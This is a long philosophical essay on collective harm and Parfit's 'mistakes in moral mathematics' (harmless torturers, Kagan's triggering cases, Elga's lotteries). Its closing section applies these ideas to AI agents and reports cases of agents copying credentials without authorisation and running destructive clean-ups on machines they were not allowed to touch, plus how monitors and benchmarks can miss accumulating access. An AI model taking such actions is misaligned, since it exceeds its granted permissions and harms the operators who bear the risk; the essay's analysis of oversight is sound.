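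Very small effects matter too if enough people feel them. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but together they lose more than half an hour.

The last mistake Parfit describes is to think that effects nobody could notice cannot make an act right or wrong. Anyone who believes this cannot explain why the nine hundred should give up their water.

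### Two explanations of the wrong

Parfit first explains the torturers' wrongdoing by what each does alone. Suppose every turn of a switch adds the same small amount of pain, d. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer added 1,000 × d to one person's pain. A Harmless Torturer adds d to the pain of each of 1,000 people. The total is the same, so he acts just as wrongly as before.

This explanation assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Parfit defends the assumption with the kind of argument that Voorhoeve and Binmore later used against Quinn. If adding a thousandth of a pint of water never made the men's thirst less painful, because no one could notice the difference, then a whole pint would relieve it no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that people can be slightly wrong about how bad their own pain is. A man may mind his thirst a little less,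 or have a slightly weaker desire for it to stop, without being able to tell.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objects to Parfit's assumption that "at least as bad as" is a transitive relation between pains. She asks how we could know that it is transitive if people can be mistaken about their pain. We would need to know clearly what the phrase describes. Counting labels, as Arntzenius and McCarthy proposed for the self-torturer, partly answers her question, since it could reveal differences in the victims' pain that they would miss in a single comparison.

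Parfit also offers an explanation for people who deny that pain can get imperceptibly worse. It appeals to what the torturers do together. On this account, a person acts wrongly by acting in a certain way if:

- the outcome is worse if people suffer more;
- he belongs to a group whose members could each act in that way;
- they will make other people suffer if enough of them do so;
- they will cause the most suffering if they all do so;
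- each of them knows this and believes that enough of them will act.

In 1984, Parfit preferred this explanation because it was less controversial, although he himself believed in imperceptible harms.

### When only one torturer comes to work

To test the two explanations, Parfit imagines a day when only one torturer turns up. Natural causes have already left the victims in as much pain as five hundred turns would. The Single Torturer presses his button, which has the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. He knows that nobody will notice the difference and that nobody else will act.

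Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, the effects of a Harmless Torturer's own act cannot explain why he acts wrongly on an ordinary day, since the Single Torturer's act has the same effects.

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) later found a reason to trust his own reaction. He replaces the Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, whose uncle offers him a turn on the machine. The switches are already halfway up. The uncle says lightning caused this, but perhaps he is lying and five hundred colleagues turned them up that morning. It is hard to see why the nephew should care which story is true, since the effect on the victims is the same. Likewise, someone with a pint to spare has no reason to ask whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from the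 rain.

The example is persuasive about the source of the existing pain, but less so about what happens next. One more turn seems worse if hundreds more may follow than if everyone is about to stop. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* reaches a similar conclusion about self-defence: whether it would be permissible to kill someone to stop him from inflicting a tiny harm on each of many people can depend on what others are doing.

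Another doubt is whether harms to different people can be added up. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, asks whether raising a thousand people's dials from 0 to 1 is really as bad as raising one person's dial from 0 to 1,000. He compares this with a case in which an engineer is getting painful electric shocks from a transmitter, and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup for half an hour for billions of viewers. Most people would rescue him, however many viewers were affected.

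Parfit's draft has a good reply for the case where all thousand torturers act. Under both the old method and the new one, a thousand people end up in severe pain, so the suffering is distributed in the same way. But this doesn't help with a lone torturer who gives each of a thousand comfortable people an unnoticeable increase in pain. To condemn him as severely as a torturer in the Bad Old Days, we would have to believe that tiny harms to many people can add up to something as bad as agony for one.

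### Why Parfit gave up the appeal to groups

By 1988 Parfit had decided that we never need to appeal to what people do together. One reason is that it is very hard to say who belongs to the group.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had to explain why nobody should add a pint to a full cart, where it would only make another pint overflow. He answered that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is, or would become, too large, meaning that one or more members could have stayed out without reducing the benefit. This works for the full cart, but it fails if a benefit must be noticeable, as the group explanation allows. A group of 1,000 contributors is then too large, because the men would feel no worse with 999. Groups of 500 and 101 are too large for the same reason. Under this rule, none of the nine hundred people who ought to contribute has a moral reason to do so. Nefsky explains in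 *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his further principles excluded the very acts they were meant to cover.

The obvious fix is to count only people whose acts have a real effect, even if nobody can notice it. Parfit points out in the draft that this brings back the explanation the appeal to groups was supposed to replace, because if each torturer's press adds to the victims' pain, we can object to that directly.

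Parfit also explains what the two gunmen do wrong without appealing to a group. If neither knew about the other, each had good reason to believe that his shot would kill, so each is to blame for attempting murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. The harder case is a gunman who is certain that the other will fire and has done nothing to encourage him. Parfit suggests that we may then have to look at the gunman's motives.

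In the draft, Parfit still sees a practical use in thinking about groups. A driver in Los Angeles who fails to repair his exhaust purifier may find it hard to feel that he is doing anything serious. It may help him to remember that he and other drivers are together damaging people's lungs. Parfit prefers to imagine all the effects of one's act falling on a single person. Someone who would never impose that much pollution on one neighbour should not feel better about spreading it over a city. Parfit grants that hurting one person badly may deserve more blame than hurting thousands a little, since it can take more brutality.

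### Which acts belong to the set

Other philosophers have tried to save the idea that an act can be wrong because of the set it belongs to. Parfit originally proposed looking for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm to the victim by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen and leaves out Fred Astaire, Parfit's example of a bystander. But suppose five people stand on the platform that needs only four. Any two could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so ten different pairs pass the test, and none includes everyone who took part.

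Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, describes a dispute about whether Parfit found a real mistake. Frank Jackson thinks he did not. Parfit describes the mistake as the belief that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act matter, and Jackson considers this belief a truism. Even with better wording, Jackson sees no mistake for consequentialists to avoid. In his view, if each of two gunmen is certain to fire whatever the other does, neither makes a difference and neither acts wrongly. Ben Eggleston agrees about the wording but thinks there is a real mistake behind it, namely judging an act in isolation from the acts connected with it. He thinks correcting this mistake commits Parfit to saying that mere participation matters morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for refusing to credit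 each rescuer with a share of the lives saved.

Petersson thinks both have overlooked the possibility that an act can help cause a harm even if the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a slow poison, and Y shoots him dead before it takes effect. The bullet killed him, even though he would have died that evening without it. Petersson proposes that an act belongs to a harmful set because of its own tendency to cause the harm, not because of its relation to other people's acts. On this view, an act can be wrong because of its effects even if the harm would have occurred without it.

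This account sensibly includes each torturer in the set, because he sends more current through the victims, and leaves out Fred Astaire, who does not. But it explains less well why a torturer should leave the set. He can admit that he is one of the causes of the agony and still ask what good it would do to stay at home.

Shrader-Frechette has the more practical worry that Parfit's principle applies to people who know that enough others will act, and outside philosophical examples people can often deny knowing this. She reports that fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962 reached about 400,000 American servicemen. Thousands of veterans or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could rarely prove that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had occurred. When people in Michigan sued over the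 drug diethylstilbestrol, nobody could trace each victim's injury to a particular manufacturer, so the court divided liability by market share.

She also complains that Parfit treats pain as the only kind of harm and ignores risk. A painless dose of a dangerous chemical may harm someone just by making cancer more likely. The charge that he ignores risk is only partly fair, since ignoring small chances is one of the five mistakes he warns against. She recommends assessing the probability of harm instead of asking whether an act belongs to a harmful set. This is good advice about pollution, but it doesn't solve Parfit's main puzzle, because the Harmless Torturers know exactly who will act and what will happen.

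### What an act might do together with others

Spiekermann shows what any solution has to give up. He sets out four claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
2. An act is wrong only if we should expect it to cause harm that somebody experiences.
3. Sometimes many contributions together cause such harm, although no single contribution ever changes what anyone experiences.
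4. It is wrong to make such a contribution.

Glover rejects the second claim, because he counts fractions of a noticeable harm. Spiekermann rejects the first, because he suggests that an act can also be wrong for what it might cause together with other acts. A torturer therefore has to think ahead about what others may do and how his turn could combine with theirs.

Spiekermann keeps the third claim because he thinks our senses cannot register very small changes. But the arguments about Quinn's dial count against it, because they imply that at least one torturer's turn must change what the victims feel.

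Spiekermann's proposal also needs to limit which combinations count. Nefsky shows why with an example against a similar theory. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would die in the crush, but that gives one person no reason to avoid the street on an ordinary afternoon.

### Helping without making a difference

Most people in this debate assume that nobody can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky's own solution, published in a 2017 paper, is to reject this assumption. On her view, pouring a pint into the cart can help relieve the men's thirst even if they would have felt the same without that pint. A torturer's turn can help cause agony in the same way.

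An act can help only if the outcome is still open. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, her latest statement of the view, Nefsky (2023) compares Drops of Water with a case in which Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the rest of the cart, however many people contribute. The men will then get their water anyway, so adding a pint achieves nothing. In the original case, they may go on suffering because too few people contribute, so each person has a reason to give that he lacks in the machine case, or at least a much stronger one.

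The paper argues that taking part in a group's success cannot replace this kind of reason. In one example, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars with their combined $15, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren hold that people have a reason to add to whatever a beneficial group is contributing, which implies that the third person should put in the quarter. Nefsky finds this implausible, because the quarter is useless to the hikers.

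Nefsky adds that if a useless contribution were enough to count as taking part, someone with a pint of water could pour a single drop into the cart and keep the rest. He would have added to the water, as the theory requires, but if everyone did the same, the men would stay thirsty. A solution has to explain why people should give the whole pint, and she thinks it can do so only by showing that the pint is useful.

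Her account is less straightforward for the last torturer. The other 999 have already pressed their buttons, so the victims will be in severe pain whatever he does. Nefsky still thinks he has some reason not to press, even though the outcome is no longer open. She treats this as a separate problem and compares it with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research that someone else will do if he refuses. Many people think George has a strong reason to refuse even if the weapons will be just as bad without him. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the first and last torturers' reasons not to press need different explanations, although both press the same button and add the same amount of current.

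*What is the point of helping? (2020)* argues that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the reason Nefsky gives. It is hard to say what one pint did for the men if they would have felt just as well without it. Nefsky can reply that the men might have stayed thirsty because too few such pints were given. That explains why the men need many people to contribute, but each person can still ask what his own pint adds.

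Parfit's later view gives a simpler answer if pain can get better or worse without anyone noticing. Each pint of water then relieves a thousand men a little, and each press of the button hurts a thousand victims a little, so the Harmless Torturer's excuse that he made no difference is false.

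## Does a tiny contribution carry its share of the expected harm?

Parfit's later answer to the Harmless Torturers works only if pain can get worse without anyone noticing. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) finds this hard to believe, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He accepts that a single contribution to a collective harm will probably do nothing, but argues that it is still wrong because it has a small chance of causing a great deal of harm.

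The argument is meant for consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. They seem unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, even if a thousand such acts together cause a disaster. Kagan thinks such acts come in two kinds.

In a triggering case, most contributions change nothing and a few each set off a large harm. Kagan's example is a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The villagers can take extra fish up to some unknown number and the stock will recover, but if they take one more, the population will crash. In an imperceptible-difference case, every contribution changes something, such as the current in a torture machine or the number of particles darkening the sky, but never enough for anyone to notice. Many real cases may be mixtures of the two.

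### One chicken in twenty-five

Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a diner gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. A butcher doesn't phone the farm every time he sells a bird. Suppose he waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another crate of 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing, and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more birds to suffer. The expected harm is

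1/25 × 25 = 1 bird.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected harm. If every T-th sale triggers an order for T more birds, it is 1/T × T, which is again one bird, so the shopper doesn't need to know what T is.

Kagan points out that a buyer makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, whatever the buyer's place in line. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The 50th sale triggered the second crate, but if that buyer had stayed away, the next customer would have triggered it. With 66 sales the butcher would have ordered the same two crates, so none of the 67 buyers made a difference. If the shop sells exactly 150, all 150 buyers made a difference, because with 149 sales the butcher would have ordered five crates and not six. Someone with no idea of the total should put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one bird.

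Kagan's general formula covers any number of people, n. Together their acts do some good, g, and a greater harm, B. Each act produces an equal part of the good and has a 1 in n chance of triggering the whole harm. The expected value of one act is then

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n.

Each person gets a certain small benefit and runs a small risk of causing the whole harm. If the total harm of the acts outweighs their total benefit, each act has a negative expected value. For example, if a hundred villagers each take an extra fish worth 10 units, and a crash would do the village 5,000 units of harm, the expected value of taking one fish is (1,000 − 5,000)/100 = −40.

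The expected harm, B/n, equals the share of the total that Parfit warned against assigning to each member of a group. Kagan also rejects that way of counting, but B/n here is a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so it changes if the probability does. Kagan imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper's purchase will then make no difference, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists cannot object to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken.

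### When sales never come near the trigger

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know something close to what the Friends of Chicken Consumption know. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in his stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

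One sale could therefore trigger the production of 5,000 extra shirts. A customer's chance of triggering them is far lower than the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning implies, because Richard is almost certain not to sell exactly 18,001 shirts. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore far less than one extra shirt. Richard's unsold shirts act as a buffer between what customers do and what he produces.

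Suppose that monthly sales to other customers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, so they fall within 1,000 of the average in about nineteen months out of twenty. One more sale then has the following effects.

| Average monthly sales | Chance of triggering the larger print run | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| 16,000 | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.001 |
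| 17,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.5 |
| 18,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

Richard's business is in the top row, where a customer who buys a shirt should expect to add almost nothing. In the bottom row, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to add four. So the expected effect of a sale can be far below one shirt or well above it, depending on how close sales are to the trigger.

Budolfson thinks meat production has buffers at every stage. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants. Ranchers with their own land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and if conditions worsen they may feed the animals less instead of keeping fewer. He argues that even small buffers, if they are reliable, make it almost impossible for one purchase to affect production, just as a modest but secure lead in the polls makes it almost impossible for one vote to decide a large election.

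Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), replies that buffers move the triggers further apart but do not remove them. Unlike Richard's customer, who knows how many shirts he sells and where the trigger is, a shopper buying chicken knows neither the sales nor the trigger. Hedden admits to having no idea, even roughly, how many chickens the world eats in a year, and doubts that industry experts could locate the triggers over the long run. Someone equally ignorant about Richard's business might think sales could be anywhere in the 5,000 shirts between one trigger and the next. For that person, the chance that one purchase sets off a trigger is again 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect is one shirt.

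Hedden also thinks Budolfson overlooks long-term effects. Ranchers may raise as many cattle as they can afford this year whatever the price of beef, but lower profits leave them with less to spend next year, and some may switch to sheep. Chappell adds, in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that people considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be unsure how many others will soon do the same, so they cannot be confident that demand will stay where it is.

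Hedden is more convincing about chicken, since a buyer can know that buffers exist without knowing that the nearest trigger is far away. And if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only a hundredth of a bird in expectation. But Hedden concedes that pure logic can't show that a contribution carries its full share of the expected harm. That depends on what the person knows, and voters with good polls may know quite a lot about how close an election is.

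A contribution may also carry less than its share because somebody else would make it instead. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of a government that caps carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits. If I buy fewer carbon-intensive products, the firms that make them need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount instead. John Broome has estimated that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm. Venkatesh thinks the true figure is lower, because if the driver didn't make the trip, other people would emit some of that carbon anyway.

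Nefsky argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that judging drives by their expected harm leads to the wrong conclusions, however large or small that harm is. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies constantly, and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to go hiking. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. The two drives then have the same expected value, so by that standard either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks Lavish is plainly doing something wrong and Green is not.

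Orthodox decision theory faced the same difficulty with the smoker, and a consequentialist can similarly reply that Green's rare outing probably means more to her than one more Sunday drive means to Lavish. But if the two trips are equally valuable, expected harm cannot explain why we should judge someone who takes one a year differently from someone who takes fifty.

### Can a harm have no trigger at all?

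Kagan's formula doesn't help if a contribution has no chance of making a difference. He imagines a torture machine with one victim and a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. If no single switch ever affects how the victim feels, the expected harm of flipping one is zero, so even the slightest benefit to the person who flips it outweighs the expected harm.

Kagan responds that pure imperceptible-difference cases are impossible. His argument is much like Voorhoeve and Binmore's objection to Quinn, but it starts from what the victim says. The victim says he is not in pain with no switches on and says he is in pain with a thousand on, so his answer must change somewhere in between. Kagan concludes that the victim's feelings change there too, since the victim is simply reporting how he feels.

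The victim might hesitate for the first time before saying no, or report mild discomfort on eleven occasions out of a hundred instead of ten. Arntzenius and McCarthy looked for similar differences on Quinn's dial. Any such change, however slight, makes the machine a triggering case. Kagan concludes that all the cases are of this kind, and he answers his title question, "Do I Make a Difference?", with "I might."

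Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 with a dilemma. *No Free Lunch* (Barnett, 2018) sets it out using thirsty travellers instead of torture victims. One version of Kagan's argument does not rely on what the victim says about his pain. He has no pain at the start, so if no switch makes his pain worse, he has none at the end. Nefsky objects that this is the paradox of the heap presented as a simple proof. Philosophers disagree about how to solve that paradox, so Kagan cannot just assume an answer.

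The other version relies on the victim's reports, which must change at some point. But Nefsky sees no reason to think the reports match his sensations perfectly. Hedden suggests, for example, that tissue damage might influence what the victim says without affecting how he feels.

The first objection is weaker than it may seem. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. But these theories do not imply that anyone can perceive the threshold. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes about pain, an act could cross the threshold without doing any harm that matters.

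Nefsky also gives an example that involves no sensations. A committee divides a supply of clean water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. Giving one community a few more drops would not make the division less fair, though giving it enough extra drops would. We could not find out which drop matters by asking people about their experience.

Hedden thinks a simpler argument covers both pain and fairness. "Exactly as painful as" and "exactly as fair as" are both transitive, so if the first and last states differ, some neighbouring states must differ too. We are tempted to call neighbouring states equal only because we confuse "exactly" with "almost exactly".

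Hedden responds to the objection that differences too small for anyone to detect have no moral importance by imagining an animal that feels pain but cannot make judgements about its own experiences. It cannot judge one pain to be worse than another, however much they differ, yet intense pain is obviously worse for it than slight pain. If so, a difference can matter even when the one who feels it cannot detect it.

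Even so, Hedden rejects Kagan's claim that every collective harm has a trigger. Suppose each switch makes the victim's pain slightly more intense, but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back. Burning pain might be neither better nor worse than slightly milder throbbing pain, without the two being equally bad. Philosophers say such options are on a par. In that case, no single switch would make the outcome worse, although a thousand would make it far worse. This cannot happen when only the intensity changes, but Hedden takes the possibility seriously for carbon emissions because their effects are so varied.

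### Thirsty travellers on a staircase

Barnett looks for an argument against the claim that one drop of water can never make a thirsty person suffer more or less. The argument has to avoid both parts of Nefsky's dilemma.

Ten thousand travellers suffering from thirst find a staircase with 10,000 steps and a canteen on each. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint. With one traveller on each step, the person at the bottom proposes that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step. She would gain almost a pint, and the others would lose only a drop each. If one drop never matters, none of them would be worse off, so the total suffering should fall. But if the travellers are all alike, nothing important would change, because there would still be one person on every step.

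If they made the same move 10,000 times, they would all be back where they started, although every move supposedly reduced their suffering. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) show in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions* that three people are enough to produce such a circle. Suppose for simplicity that one drop more or less makes no difference to anyone, but two drops make a difference. Alice has three drops, Bob two and Carla one. In each rotation, the person with one drop gets three and the others lose one. Each rotation therefore reduces their suffering, but after three rotations they have their original shares again.

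Carlson and colleagues also consider rejecting Barnett's assumption that a group cannot suffer more unless one of its members does. Similar assumptions are false for some other states of mind. If Alice and Bob understand the same three things about the university system, and Alice forgets one of them but learns a fourth, they may understand the system better as a pair, though neither understands it better alone. Perhaps the 9,999 travellers who move down a step also suffer more as a group, though none of them suffers more alone. People would then have a reason to give their pints even if no single traveller would feel better.

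Carlson and colleagues use a two-person example to rule out this escape. In it, Dee and Ed each need at least 100 more drops to suffer any less.

| Arrangement | Dee | Ed | Compared with the previous arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 drops | 500 drops | |
| Second | 600 drops | 401 drops | Dee suffers less, Ed the same |
| Third | 501 drops | 501 drops | Ed suffers less, Dee the same |

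Each change helps one person and makes no difference to the other, so there are no losers whose joint suffering could have increased. The third arrangement must therefore involve less suffering than the first. But it gives Dee and Ed only one extra drop each, though helping either of them was supposed to take a hundred. Carlson and colleagues show that the argument also works if the number of drops needed is vague.

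This is a strong case against the claim that no drop ever matters. But as Carlson and colleagues point out, it shows only that some drop makes a difference, and there may be long stretches in which none does. So it does not establish Barnett's conclusion that the travellers will suffer more if you keep your pint. A donor who doesn't know which drops make a difference has a chance of helping, which is all Kagan claimed.

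In a 2022 reply to Barnett, Martin Montminy argues that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a tiny contribution makes a difference. He therefore rejects both the view that such contributions make a difference and the view that they never do. If he is right, a donor may be unable to say that her pint will help, but she also cannot say that it definitely won't, so her excuse for keeping it fails.

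### A lottery over a thousand settings

Since critics question Barnett's assumption about groups, Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, works with a single victim. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands determines the setting of a machine that causes discomfort. A person might defend raising a hand with two claims:

- No setting is worse for the victim than the one before.
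- If nothing is at stake except one person's well-being, an act that is guaranteed not to make that person worse off is permissible.

"Guaranteed" here means that the victim will be no worse off however many other people raise their hands. Elga shows that the two claims cannot both be true, by comparing two lotteries with a thousand equally likely tickets. In the low lottery, the tickets give the victim settings 0 to 999. In the high lottery, each ticket gives her the next setting up, so they run from 1 to 1000. The argument then goes as follows:

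1. Suppose that no setting is worse than the one before. Then, whichever ticket comes up, the victim is no worse off with the high lottery.
2. By the second claim, it is therefore permissible to give her the high lottery instead of the low one.
3. If this is permissible when only her well-being is at stake, the high lottery is not worse for her.
4. But the high lottery is worse for her. Every setting from 1 to 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance in both lotteries. The only difference is that the high lottery has the same chance of setting 1000 where the low one has a chance of setting 0.

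Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of the two claims must be false.

Elga supports the last step with a more familiar bet. Suppose you have a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning $1 billion, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a one in a million chance of a year of extreme discomfort. You should refuse, even if both tickets also give you the same chances of other prizes that are too strange to rank.

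The argument does not rely on what the victim says about her pain, on any assumption about the suffering of groups, or on the assumption that "exactly as painful as" is transitive. It is compatible with different theories of vagueness, including those on which it is true that some setting is worse than the one before, but not true of any particular setting that it is worse.

However, Elga does not say which of the two claims is false. In Hedden's example with throbbing and burning pain, no setting is worse than the one before, so if Elga's other assumptions are right, the second claim must be false there. An act could then be wrong even though it was guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. Elga also does not show that any particular person harms the victim, or even that raising a hand is wrong. He refutes one argument that it is permissible, and sets aside the argument that the chance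 of doing harm is too small to matter.

The same reasoning applies to Quinn's dial if we count the money the man has earned by each setting, because he is still much worse off at 1000 than at 0. So either some turn of the dial makes him worse off despite the payment, or a turn can be impermissible even though it is guaranteed not to make him worse off.

Elga's lotteries also give Kagan's formula a firmer basis. Suppose that you have no idea how many of the other 999 people will raise their hands, and think every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. If you keep your hand down, the victim faces the low lottery. If you raise it, she faces the high one. Writing h(n) for the harm of setting n, the expected harm of raising your hand is

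[h(1) + h(2) + … + h(1000)]/1000 − [h(0) + h(1) + … + h(999)]/1000 = [h(1000) − h(0)]/1000.

All the settings in between cancel out, so you do exactly a thousandth of the total harm in expectation, wherever the triggers are. Hedden uses a similar comparison to argue that people shouldn't flip their switches even when the pains are on a par. But the result depends on your being completely uncertain about what the others will do. If you know that all 999 others will raise their hands, the expected harm is the difference between settings 999 and 1000, which could be much more than a thousandth of the total or nothing at all.

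Even if a contribution carries its full share of the harm, that share may be too small to outweigh what the contributor gains. Nefsky imagines a thousand torturers who share one victim and each get a pleasant back massage for taking part. If the victim's agony amounts to 1,000 units and each massage is worth 2, every torturer does 1 unit of expected harm for 2 units of pleasure. Kagan's formula then implies that none of them does anything wrong.

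Chappell replies that this has nothing to do with tiny contributions. In Nefsky's example, the massages together are worth 2,000 units, so the torturers gain more than the victim loses. Anyone who still condemns them must believe that many small pleasures cannot justify one person's agony, and would also have to condemn a single torturer who flipped all the switches and gave a thousand people the massages.

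## What follows for judging an AI agent's preparatory actions one at a time?

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, such as running commands or editing files. During a long task, an agent may take many preparatory actions, which make its later work easier but don't complete any part of the task. Someone who approves each of these on its merits could end up giving the agent far more access than they would have agreed to at the start. This looks a lot like Quinn's dial, though the comparison is an analogy, not a finding from research on AI agents.

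### Sixteen small requests

Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its billing software running. An engineer scores each of the agent's preparatory actions for the risk it adds and approves any that score 5 or less. In the first week, the agent makes four requests.

| Request | Benefit | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Save the database password | It can restart a failed job at night without waking anyone | 3 |
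| Schedule a nightly job | It finds errors before customers do | 2 |
| Keep a test server after the test | The next test can start at once | 2 |
| Get permission to change the payments code | It can fix a bug itself | 4 |

The engineer approves all four, which together add 11 points of risk. Over the next three weeks, the agent makes the same requests for three other services that the billing software relies on, and she approves those too. The agent now holds four passwords, runs four nightly jobs, keeps four spare servers and can change the code of four services. The total risk is 44 points. The company would have accepted only about 20, so it would have refused if the agent had asked for all this on the first day. The eighth request passed that limit by raising the total from 18 to 22.

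These numbers are invented, but agents do sometimes take credentials without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a job that could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden stores of credentials on the local machine, copied access tokens to the machine running the job, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running, but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. The maintenance agent behaves better because it asks first, but it still ends up with too much access.

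### Where the analogy holds

The engineer's position is much like the self-torturer's. Each request brings a small risk and an obvious benefit. She knows that 44 points is too many, but she cannot say exactly how many passwords an agent should hold. The sixteenth request looks as good as the fourth, because each adds 4 points of risk and lets the agent fix a bug. As Voorhoeve and Binmore would predict, she may overlook a small difference in risk sixteen times in a row when the benefit is plain.

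But the company can log every change and count the saved passwords, unlike an increase in pain that nobody can feel, so it doesn't need to settle whether neighbouring settings feel the same. The only thing unclear is how much access is too much.

The company can also turn its dial back by cancelling a password, stopping a nightly job or switching off a server, so going one request too far need not matter much. But cancelling access does not undo everything the agent did while it had it. In another case that OpenAI describes, a user authorised an agent to delete three remote machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

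Quinn's man both takes the steps and suffers the pain, whereas here the agent takes the steps and the company bears the risk. The agent's preferences may be consistent. It might always prefer more access to less, because access helps with the task. The orthodox advice to replace circular preferences with transitive ones would then have no effect on the agent. Any circularity would be in the company's judgements, and a company can change its approval procedure more easily than a man can change his feelings about pain.

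The requests might instead come from sixteen agents that make one each. No agent would then have too much access, and the company's position would be closer to that of the harmless torturers' victims. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines a related case in which several agents share systems. Their operators tell each agent which resources it is responsible for, but the platform does not enforce the assignment. A limit on each agent's access will not prevent their combined access from growing if nobody adds it up.

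### A reviewer without the history

Suppose a different engineer handles each request and sees none of the others. Each engineer is then like the amnesiac self-torturer, who accepted every offer because he thought it was the only one. None of the sixteen engineers has made a mistake, given what they know, but the company has, because it knew more requests would come and divided them up so that nobody would see them together.

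Showing the engineers a log of past requests might not be enough, because a busy reviewer can take fifteen approvals as fifteen reasons to approve the next request. A list of what the agent holds now, beside what the company expected it to hold, would be more useful. An engineer who started yesterday could see from that list that something had gone wrong, even without knowing how.

Automated monitors can miss the same thing. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, a monitor rated the last turn of each simulated coding session for severity. The second-highest level covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. None of the maintenance agent's requests seems likely to reach that level. But OpenAI also lists among its safeguards automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe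 patterns that aren't clear from any single moment, and the company in the example needs something similar.

Tests of overreach tend to look for one bad action. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives each action an agent takes, aₖ, a score y(aₖ) of 1 if it violates the stated scope of the task and 0 if it does not. The score for the whole run is

Y = max y(aₖ),

which is 1 if there is at least one violation. If each of the sixteen requests is acceptable, every y is 0 and so is Y, although the total is 44. The benchmark does interpret each action in the context of the whole run, so a judge could mark the eighth request as a violation if the scope included a limit on the total. Without such a limit, a test would have to compare what the agent holds at the end with what its user would have granted.

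### Compared with what?

Researchers who wanted AI systems to avoid unnecessary side effects had to decide what to compare an agent's actions with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × d.

Here d measures how far the present state is from a baseline state, and β is a weight the designer chooses. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines.

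The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one of their simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who will eat it. Since eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, the agent takes the dish off the belt. A maintenance agent with this baseline might try to prevent the company's own engineers from upgrading anything.

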